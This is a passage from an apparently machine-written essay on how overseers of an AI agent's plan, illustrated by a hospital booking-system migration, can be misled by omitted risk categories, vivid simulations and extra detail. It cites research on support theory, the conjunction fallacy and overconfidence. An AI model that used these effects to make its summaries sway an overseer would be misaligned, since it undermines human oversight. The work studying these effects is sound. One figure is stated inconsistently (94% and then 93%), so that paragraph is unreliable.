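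Asking the overseer to think of missing causes may not fix the problem. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to come up with more causes of failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Finding many causes felt difficult, and people with less knowledge apparently took this difficulty as a sign that few others existed. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they remembered.

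People judged a category's importance about the same whether the fault tree only named it or listed every fault in it. But when the researchers split one category into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same faults. So a summary can name a category without listing its faults and have little effect on the reader's judgement, but omitting the category can change that judgement a great deal.

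### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. People judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them must be:

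P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. The theory also assumes that a general description has no more support than a list of the specific possibilities it covers, and that the list has no more support than the total for those possibilities when people judge them separately. Psychologists call replacing a general description with such a list "unpacking".

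Suppose the head of outpatient services is judging how likely the move to a new booking system is to go wrong. "The move goes well" has a support of 6 and "the move goes wrong" has 2, so the judged chance of failure is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. A new summary then names three ways the move could fail. A broken link to billing has a support of 1.5, leftover duplicate records have 1.5, and unprepared clerks have 1. If the support for failure is the full sum of these, it is 4, and the judged chance of failure rises to 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%, even though the plan and the hospital haven't changed.

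Unpacking success has the opposite effect. If the summary lists three separate benefits and mentions failure only in general terms, support for success might rise from 6 to 8, and the judged chance of failure would fall to 20%.

Doctors showed the same tendency in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995). The researchers asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the possibilities it covered a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long list.

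Unpacking can also change what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. A CT scan of the head was recommended by 20% of the students when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and by 32% when it also mentioned four other conditions. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an overseer's decision, since the facts were the same and only the list of possibilities changed.

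Koehler and colleagues proposed that people pay even less attention to unnamed possibilities when the main one looks convincing. In their model, unnamed possibilities keep only a fraction of the support they would have if named separately. That fraction is 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the support for the main possibility and b is a positive constant.

For example, suppose b is 0.05 and the ways the hospital's move could go wrong would have a total support of 6 if the summary named them. If success has a support of 4, the unnamed failures keep 80% of their support, and the judged chance of success is 45% instead of 40%. If success has a support of 10, the unnamed failures keep only half of their support, and the judged chance is 77% instead of 63%. The model fitted the researchers' data well, though most of their experiments were about guessing students' university subjects. The model suggests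 that a persuasive summary could make it especially easy to overlook problems the summary doesn't mention.

### When naming causes doesn't raise the judged risk

Later experiments show that unpacking doesn't always raise a probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples didn't change the judged probability and naming unusual ones lowered it. An earlier paper by Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also reported results that contradict support theory. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100%.

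*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, discusses an example from this research. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", probably because they thought about the three named diseases instead of the more common ones that would otherwise have come to mind.

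The variety of the examples matters too. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people judged an event more likely when the examples given were varied than when they were similar. For instance, people thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". A summary that names three software faults might therefore keep an overseer thinking only about software. Naming a software fault, a staffing problem and a harm to patients would probably bring more of the plan's risks to mind.

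The effect can also be small when people know the task well. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 people with experience planning searches for lost hikers and hunters. They estimated the chance that a missing hunter had left the search area. Half of them then considered five ways he could have left, and their average estimate rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five parts of the search area, and their average estimate fell from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate of the possibility they had considered in detail. They may have been reluctant to move far from the answer they had already given.

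Even so, the possibility a plan leaves out can be the one that matters. According to Hill, long delays in finding a lost person most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners are slow to extend it.

These exceptions weaken the claim that a longer list of dangers always worries people more. They cast less doubt on the finding about missing categories, which appeared among students, mechanics and people with different levels of knowledge.

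### "Some disruption is possible"

Suppose the agent's summary for the hospital ends with "some disruption is possible", which is true of almost any plan. Readers can't judge the odds from "possible", and even a more definite phrase such as "quite unlikely" can mean 5% to one reader and 20% to another. "Some disruption" is also a catch-all, like "all other problems" in the fault tree. It could mean anything from a longer telephone queue to patients who never get an appointment.

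A more useful ending (with invented figures) might be:

> The move has a 70% chance of finishing by month nine. The link to billing may fail, which would mean paying for both systems (15%). Leftover duplicate records may leave some patients without reminders (10%). Patients who can't use the website may stop booking (20%).

This is still only 45 words, but it mentions a cost, a risk to care and a problem of access, and the overseer can now ask about each one. The percentages also have to refer to the whole plan. If each of the hospital's 12 steps has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 22%. An overseer who reads only "2% per step" may not do that calculation. Slovic and colleagues make a similar point about seat belts. A fatal accident happens only about once in 3.5 million car trips, but the chance of dying in one over 50 years of driving is about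 1%.

The summary can safely leave out the technical reasons why the billing link might fail, because the overseer already knows that it might. Some omissions also make a text clearer. *Evaluation of a new design solution* describes a chart that many readers mistook for a ranking of hospitals, although it could show only whether each hospital was better than average, average or worse. Taking out the details that suggested a ranking removed no information that readers could properly use.

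Leaving out the missed reminders would be more serious, because nothing else in the summary would bring them to mind. It helps to check whether another item covers the omitted problem. If none does, the author has left out a whole class of failure, even if describing it would have taken only one line.

Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of failure that experts tend to overlook, and most have an equivalent at the hospital. Poorly trained staff may make mistakes. Harm may build up slowly, for example if older patients gradually stop coming. People may respond to a safety measure by taking less care, as when clerks stop checking appointments because the new system is supposed to catch errors. One fault can also disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.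 The hospital would have a similar weakness if its booking system and its emergency telephone line used the same network.

Naming more dangers can also make people worry too much. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by explaining why each possible leak is unlikely, but instead surprises them with how many things could go wrong. In one of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, each group of doctors estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient. The four average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the published frequency. A list of possible failures therefore needs to include the probability of each one and the plan's overall chance of success.

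## Detailed simulations: why one vivid future seems likely

Since a summary can mislead by leaving things out, the hospital could ask for a detailed simulation instead. It might run to twenty pages and follow the eye clinic's clerks hour by hour through their first week with the new booking screen. The head of outpatient services could then see problems that no summary has room for. But people often find a story more likely as details are added, even though each detail makes it less likely that the whole story will come true.

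### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a statement that two or more things are all true. By the conjunction rule, it can't be more probable than any of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The hospital's move could finish late with or without a failed billing link, so a late finish is at least as probable as a late finish with a failed link. Adding a condition to a story can lower its probability but never raise it.

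The probability that every step in a sequence succeeds is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Suppose each of the hospital's 12 steps has a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^12, or about 54%. For a 90% chance of completing the plan without a failure, each step would need about a 99.1% chance of success.

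Real steps are rarely independent. For example, a careless clean-up of patient records in step 2 makes trouble more likely when the agent copies the appointments in step 5. If all the failures happened in the same 5% of futures, the chance of a flawless plan would be 95%. If no two failures happened together, it would be 40%, because the twelve 5% risks would add up to 60%. A failed step also may not ruin the plan, since the hospital could lose a month and carry on.

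A story's chance of happening therefore differs from the chance of its outcome. In the simulation of the eye clinic, 31 callers are waiting at ten o'clock on the Monday of week 23, and a supervisor finds a workaround on Wednesday. This exact sequence almost certainly won't happen, but that is no reason to reject the plan. The overseer cares whether the queue clears within a week or so, and many other stories end that way. It is a mistake to judge the chance of that outcome by how believable one story is.

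### Forecasters and the diplomatic crisis

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether experts make this mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The table gives the average answers to this and two similar questions as geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates.

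| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

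The forecasters gave an invasion and a break in relations together more than three times the probability of a break alone. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the invasion, which supplies a reason for the break. People naturally consider how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that high probability raises their estimate for both events together.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an event when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely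 in itself and wouldn't otherwise have come to mind. A well-written simulation has many such causes.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken the shorter version to mean a break in relations without an invasion. But the longer version may have reminded people of a danger the others had overlooked, as naming a cause in a summary can. Either the average estimate for the shorter version was too low or the average for the longer version was too high, and the results don't show which. Relations continued through 1983, which is consistent with both estimates. In either case, the forecasters' answers depended heavily on which version they read.

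Tversky and Kahneman also argue that judging by stories makes plans in particular seem more likely to succeed than they are. A plan succeeds through one series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each seem far-fetched. At the hospital, each step has only a 5% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails is 46%.

An honest planner can produce the same bias by simulating only the most likely course of events. If a plan's steps are independent and each succeeds more than half the time, the most likely course is the one in which they all succeed. Yet in a plan with 30 such steps, each with a 95% chance of success, at least one would fail 79% of the time.

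### The dispute about wording

Psychologists have argued for decades about what such experiments show. In the best-known one, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer, which 85% chose, breaks the conjunction rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

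Experts made this error too. When 103 hospital doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they broke the rule in an average of 91% of direct comparisons. For a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, for example, doctors tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of this condition, while partial paralysis is unusual.

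Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) objected in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many people who give the "wrong" answer are not reasoning about mathematical probability. In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Linda's description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people reasonably assume they are being asked which statement fits her best. When 18 students explained "probability" in their own words, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning. Another group gave 55 paraphrases of "frequency", and 54 of them had a mathematical meaning.

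People broke the rule much less often when they were asked for counts instead of probabilities. With the word "probability" in the question, between 82% and 88% broke it. When people were asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, none of 20 broke it in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. When they were told about the 200 women but still asked to give a probability, 67% broke it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute a little under half of the difference to asking for numbers instead of a ranking, and much of the rest to the word "probability".

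Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

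Researchers can test the objection about wording by offering bets, because a bet that two things are both true can never pay out more often than a bet on one of them. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues) found the error as often with bets as with questions about probability. *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (Bonini, Tentori and Osherson) also found it frequently, using bets designed to prevent misreading. But in Tversky and Kahneman's work, offering a bet on Linda reduced the error rate from 85% to 56%, so wording probably accounts for some of the effect. Tentori and Crupi (2012) argue that the fallacy is real, but credit the critics with prompting better experiments, such as ones that list "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option.

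Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, and different students saw different descriptions. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, so the experiments also used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists".

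Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the test with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

| Description | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Repeat in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
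| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The clearer phrase removed the error only in experiment 2, where people estimated nothing else about Linda. In the other two experiments, they also judged one or more unrelated groups, which may have encouraged them to compare how well each group fitted her. But the 2021 repeat also left out the unrelated groups, and people still made the error with both phrases.

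The 2021 repeat also used a description of James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family. People gave "Republicans and artists" a slightly lower number than "Republicans", as they should. Whether an added detail makes an outcome seem likelier therefore depends on the content of the story.

The experiments in which different people saw different descriptions are more relevant to the hospital. Someone who estimates both the bare outcome and the detailed one may notice that one includes the other. An overseer with a single simulation sees only the detailed version, and counts alone often failed to prevent the error when people saw only one version.

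Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection is also less reassuring for the overseer than for the students. The head of outpatient services could sensibly take "How probable is this?" to mean "How believable is this story?" and perhaps answer that question correctly, but the answer wouldn't be an estimate of the chance that the move will finish by month nine.

### Imagining an outcome

Just picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely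 to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event can seem more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine.

Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for. They give alternatives less attention than they deserve, and remain more confident in the outcome after the exercise. In Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should have this effect.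 Reading a simulation is arguably such a task, although the people in these experiments imagined or explained the outcomes themselves.

Imagining an outcome can affect behavior as well as estimates of its likelihood. Reynolds and co-authors describe an experiment in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. They came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and imagining it also influenced whether they later complied with a request. An overseer who has spent an hour in a simulation where the plan succeeds might likewise find it easier to approve the plan.

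A vivid simulation of failure could make the same overseer too pessimistic. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They seemed to take the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. So the choice of future to simulate may influence the decision as much as the facts of the plan do.

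### Animation and realism

Animation may make people feel more strongly that an outcome is coming. In *The Propensity Effect* (2006), Roese and colleagues compared computer animations of traffic accidents with text descriptions. People who know how an event ended usually think it was more predictable than people who don't, a tendency called hindsight bias. The animations could reverse this pattern, so that people who had not yet seen the accident gave it a higher probability than people who knew it had happened. This reversal, which the researchers called the propensity effect, occurred only with animation and only when people made their estimates close to the moment of the accident.

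The effect seems to be limited to events with momentum and a visible path, such as two cars approaching each other. Most hospital events aren't like that. An animated line that climbs towards a target, or a queue that shrinks on screen, might give a similar sense of direction, but the accident experiment didn't test this. The experiment does suggest that planners shouldn't assume an animation only makes the text clearer.

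Planners may still use realistic pictures because people like them. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) propose a theory of why users and designers prefer highly realistic displays even though these displays perform poorly. They call this preference misplaced faith and attribute it to a gap between the basic science of perception and the popular beliefs that influence design. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that the explanations people preferred were not the ones that helped them most. A three-dimensional tour of the eye clinic might impress the overseer, but they would learn more of what they need for the decision from a plain chart of waiting times.

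### Details that test a plan

A detailed simulation can still reveal a clash between steps that each look sensible. In the hospital's plan, the clerks train in step 6, and the agent fixes the problems from the pilot in step 8. A simulation that followed one clerk from training to her first Monday with the new system might show that a screen had changed since she learned to use it. The hospital could then move the training or add a short refresher.

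Using a simulation in this way is consistent with the conjunction rule. The clerk's name and the day of the week may be wrong, but the order of the steps comes from the plan, and the hospital can correct it without knowing how often it would cause trouble. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A simulation in which everything goes well shows that the plan can work, which the overseer probably already believed.

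People can notice clashing details when they are close together. For example, they judged it unlikely that a man described as unimaginative was both bored by music and a jazz player in his spare time. In a twenty-page simulation, two clashing details may be fifteen pages apart, so it helps if the planner lists the dates and dependencies separately.

Some details are decisions rather than predictions. If the agent adds that the hospital will keep the old database running for 90 days after the last wave, it has changed the plan, perhaps for the better. The conjunction rule applies to two descriptions of the same plan, so it doesn't imply that a plan with more safeguards is less likely to succeed.

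Another argument for detail is that a planner who can supply it has probably thought the plan through. Whether this is true depends on how easily a bad planner could supply the same detail. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, give the standard formula for updating a belief:

O = Q × R

Here Q is the odds before seeing the evidence and O is the odds afterwards. R is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false.

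Suppose half of all plans are good, so Q is 1. If 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones come with a clear account of how the billing link will work, R is 2. A plan with such an account then has two-to-one odds of being good, or a 67% chance. But if an AI agent can write a convincing account for 95% of good plans and 95% of bad ones, R is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. A successful test on 500 real patient records would be stronger evidence, because a bad plan would be less likely to pass.

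Even details that carry no information can distort a judgement. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a set of 100 personal descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups first read several of the descriptions, including one of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him. Nothing in it favoured either profession, but the typical answer for the chance that he was an engineer was 50% in both groups. People then judged a man picked at random, with no description, and the typical answers were 30% and 70%, both correct. The useless description had led them to ignore odds they could otherwise use. An overseer who knows that half of similar projects finish late might likewise ignore that figure after reading about a calm, capable supervisor in the eye clinic.

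The useful details are those that could have counted against the plan. Tversky and Kahneman similarly say that scientific hypotheses must risk refutation to be valuable. The colour of the waiting-room chairs can't count against the hospital's plan, and neither can the supervisor's calm manner if the planner made it up.

The number of clerks can affect whether the plan works. Suppose the eye clinic gets 60 calls an hour and a booking takes six minutes on the old system. Six clerks can just keep up, and the clinic has seven. If a booking takes nine minutes on the new screen, the clinic needs nine clerks, and with seven the queue grows by about 13 callers an hour. A simulation that includes this calculation could show the plan failing on its first morning. If it uses six minutes for both systems, it can't reveal the problem, however realistic the clinic looks. Before approving the plan, the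 overseer can ask where the booking time came from and have a few clerks try the new screen.

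## When more information raises confidence but not accuracy

After checking the booking time, the head of outpatient services could ask the agent for more details, such as the supplier's service record, the clerks' rota and two years of call figures. Anyone who read it all would probably feel better prepared to decide. Psychologists have tested whether this feeling is justified. They give people information in stages, ask for a judgement and a confidence rating after each stage, and check the judgements against the right answers.

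### Patients, horses and football teams

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp ran an early experiment of this kind, which Plous describes in *Overconfidence*. Oskamp had 32 judges (8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates) read a four-part case study of Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old man. Part 1 introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked at a floral decorating studio, and the other parts covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part, the judges answered the same multiple-choice questions about him and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

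After part 1, the judges got 26% of the answers right, and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose as they read the other three parts, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The ratings of the professionals, graduate students and undergraduates didn't differ significantly, though only a large difference could be detected with groups of 8 and 6.

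Oskamp chose what the judges read, and perhaps a life story contains little that helps with such questions. In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described an experiment in which experts chose their own information. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for CIA analysts, gives the details. The experts were eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. From a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight each horse would carry, each handicapper picked the 5 he would most want to know, and then the best 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the first five finishers in each of 40 real races, with the horses' names removed, using first 5 variables, then 10, 20 and 40.

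Average accuracy stayed the same throughout. Three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three didn't change. All eight became steadily more confident.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found a similar pattern among people who knew American college football well. Art Markman describes the experiment in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). The participants predicted the winners of games from statistics such as average yards gained, without knowing which teams were playing. They predicted each result five times, starting with six measures of each team's performance and receiving six more before each new prediction, until they had 30.

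The table shows how often people in the two experiments picked the winner, and how often they expected to. The racing figures come from Collins's *Additional information*.

| Task | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse races | 5 variables | 17% | 19% |
| Horse races | 10 variables | 17% | 24% |
| Horse races | 40 variables | 17% | Over 30% |
| Football games | 6 measures | 63% | 68% |
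| Football games | 30 measures | 67% | 79% |

The handicappers did better than guessing, which would have been right 10% of the time because each race had ten horses. They had a realistic idea of their own accuracy with five variables, but with 40 they expected to be right nearly twice as often as they were. The extra statistics may have made the football experts slightly more accurate, but their confidence rose by 11 points and their accuracy by only 4. Both experiments used plain figures, so vivid detail can't explain the rise in confidence.

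The racing result doesn't show that information is useless. Each handicapper received the variables he valued most first, so the later ones probably had less to add. Later details would probably also add less in a preview that begins with the most important facts. The study was also small, and Slovic was still working on it when he gave the talk.

Extra information can also make judgements less consistent. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes a passage from the talk in which Slovic compared the rankings that handicappers gave when they judged the same race twice. They changed their rankings more when they had more variables. A handicapper who ranks the horses differently from the same data can't be right both times, so this inconsistency may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra variables.

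A single extra fact can lower accuracy. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half the participants also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans were more confident when they knew the names, and they believed the names improved their predictions. But the names made predictions less accurate, because people relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less.

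People gave too much weight to team names. The names are relevant, since a fan may know about an injury that the statistics don't reflect, but they got more weight than they deserved. Some NLP experts made the same mistake with mathematical complexity when they compared research methods. At the hospital, an overseer who recognises the software supplier's name might similarly pay less attention to how often the company's past projects finished late.

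### Why confidence keeps rising

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. They suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. Someone with 30 statistics may consider only a few, but feel as sure as if they had used all 30.

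Studies of how experts reach their decisions support this explanation. The CIA chapter describes stock market analysts who predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. Researchers also calculated the weights statistically from the predictions. In at least eight such studies in various fields, the statistical model described the experts' decisions better than the experts did. Experts tended to overestimate the importance of minor factors and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones.

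The psychologist R. N. Shepard, whom the chapter quotes, suggested that this may happen because people remember thinking about each factor at some point but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once. An overseer who has read a forty-page preview may likewise remember the page about staffing and the page about billing, and assume that the decision takes both into account.

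More information also gives people more choice about what to believe. Markman points out that performance statistics rarely all favour the same team, so someone with many of them can pick the ones that fit a conclusion they have already reached. People may reach that conclusion early. Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* describes seven studies in which people expected to wait for plenty of evidence before judging, but judged as soon as the first of it arrived. They also overpaid for longer access to information. An overseer who decides early in a long plan may read the rest mostly as reasons to feel sure.

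According to the CIA chapter, accuracy depends on knowing which variables are key and how they affect one another, and on having the right values for them. More detail about a factor the analyst has already considered improves accuracy very little, as do facts about factors that hardly affect the outcome. Both still raise confidence, because they make the conclusion seem to rest on a lot of evidence.

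In the hospital's case, another year of call figures would probably change nothing if the first two years look alike. But learning that a booking takes nine minutes instead of six would change the estimate of how many clerks the eye clinic needs, and learning that similar moves usually run late because of the link to billing would change what the overseer worries about. Each of these facts takes one sentence, so the length of a preview is a poor measure of how much the overseer can learn from it.

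Having a specific question in mind seems to help people find facts of this kind. According to the chapter, medical students who said they approached diagnosis by collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. Students who formed possible explanations and tested them apparently searched more efficiently, although the better students may simply have preferred that approach.

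Overconfidence also tends to be greatest when a task is hard. Plous describes an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were 65% confident but right only 47% of the time. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, and beyond 80% people were often underconfident. An overseer is therefore most at risk of overconfidence about outcomes that are hard to predict from the preview, such as how many older patients will stop booking.

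Regular feedback may protect against overconfidence. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or none, and they all soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster, for example, knows by the next day whether it rained. The hospital's overseer has to wait nine months, and by then the plan may have changed so much that nobody can tell whether the original forecast was sound.

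### When more information reduced overconfidence

An older experiment, *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986), found the opposite. Participants predicted quantities instead of choosing a winner. Some gave a single best estimate for each quantity. Others gave a low figure and a high figure, judging that the true value had a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If a person is well calibrated, 90% of the true values should fall between the two figures.

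The ranges were too narrow, so these people were overconfident as well. But as they received more information, they widened their ranges and their predictions became more accurate, both of which reduced their overconfidence. With less information, people gave more extreme estimates and were more certain about them.

The information in this experiment made people's predictions more accurate, whereas the handicappers' extra variables did not. When people become more accurate, they become more overconfident only if their confidence rises by more than their accuracy. The difference in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people in the 1986 experiment became less certain.

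How confidence is measured probably matters too. People who give a range have to consider how far off their best estimate could be, and extra facts may suggest reasons the true value is higher or lower. When people pick a winner, they only have to consider whether the choice is right, and every fact in its favour seems to make it safer. According to the CIA chapter, contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence. Giving a range may make contradictions harder to ignore, but no experiment described here has given the same people the same facts and compared the two measures.

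The two measures of confidence can disagree about the same person. Suppose the hospital can pay for its old booking system for only ten months, and the overseer's beliefs about how long the move will take follow a bell curve. After a short preview, the overseer expects the move to take 9.5 months, with a 90% range from 8.7 to 10.3, which implies about an 85% chance of finishing within ten months. After a longer preview, the overseer expects it to take 8.5 months, with a 90% range from 6.9 to 10.1. The range is now twice as wide, but the chance of finishing within ten months has risen to about 94%.

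This new range is twice as wide, so the overseer is less certain about the date. But the chance of finishing within ten months has risen to about 93%, so the overseer is now more certain that the plan will succeed. If the longer preview is wrong about the average, this added confidence is false, and a researcher who recorded only the width of the range would miss it.

Giving a range doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgements in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it 68% of the time.

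Asking people for more than a range can make them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some participants first stated how likely they thought each possible result was. The researchers then measured everyone's confidence with rating scales, stated probabilities or bets. Stating the likelihood of every result usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it strengthened what people already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research had found. Requiring hospital overseers to fill in a table of probabilities may therefore not make them more cautious.

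### Explanations of an AI system's answers

When an AI system advises someone, the extra information is often an explanation of its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation did not raise it further, although their confidence grew slightly over the experiment.

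The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would have done far better by copying it. Their own confidence was part of the reason they didn't. For each extra point of confidence before they saw the AI's answer, the odds that they would switch to it when it differed from their own fell by about 42%. An overseer who is falsely confident after reading a long preview may likewise be less willing to listen when a colleague or an automatic check flags a problem.

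Explanations don't always increase confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), just over 200 people received an AI's advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 with no explanation, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On average, people were only about 0.1 points more confident when the advice was correct than when it was wrong. Confidence was already so high without an explanation that it had little room to rise.

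In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), more information even made people slightly less confident. Participants repeatedly predicted the output of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Those who received more information about it had an average confidence of 4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the others, and were more accurate at any given level of confidence. Unlike an overseer judging one hospital plan, they practiced the same kind of prediction many times, so they may have learned where the classifier was hard to predict.

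The effect of an explanation therefore seems to depend on the task and the explanation's content. None of these three experiments varied only the length, so they don't show how confidence would change if an agent said the same thing in ten pages instead of one.

### Checking what an agent has done

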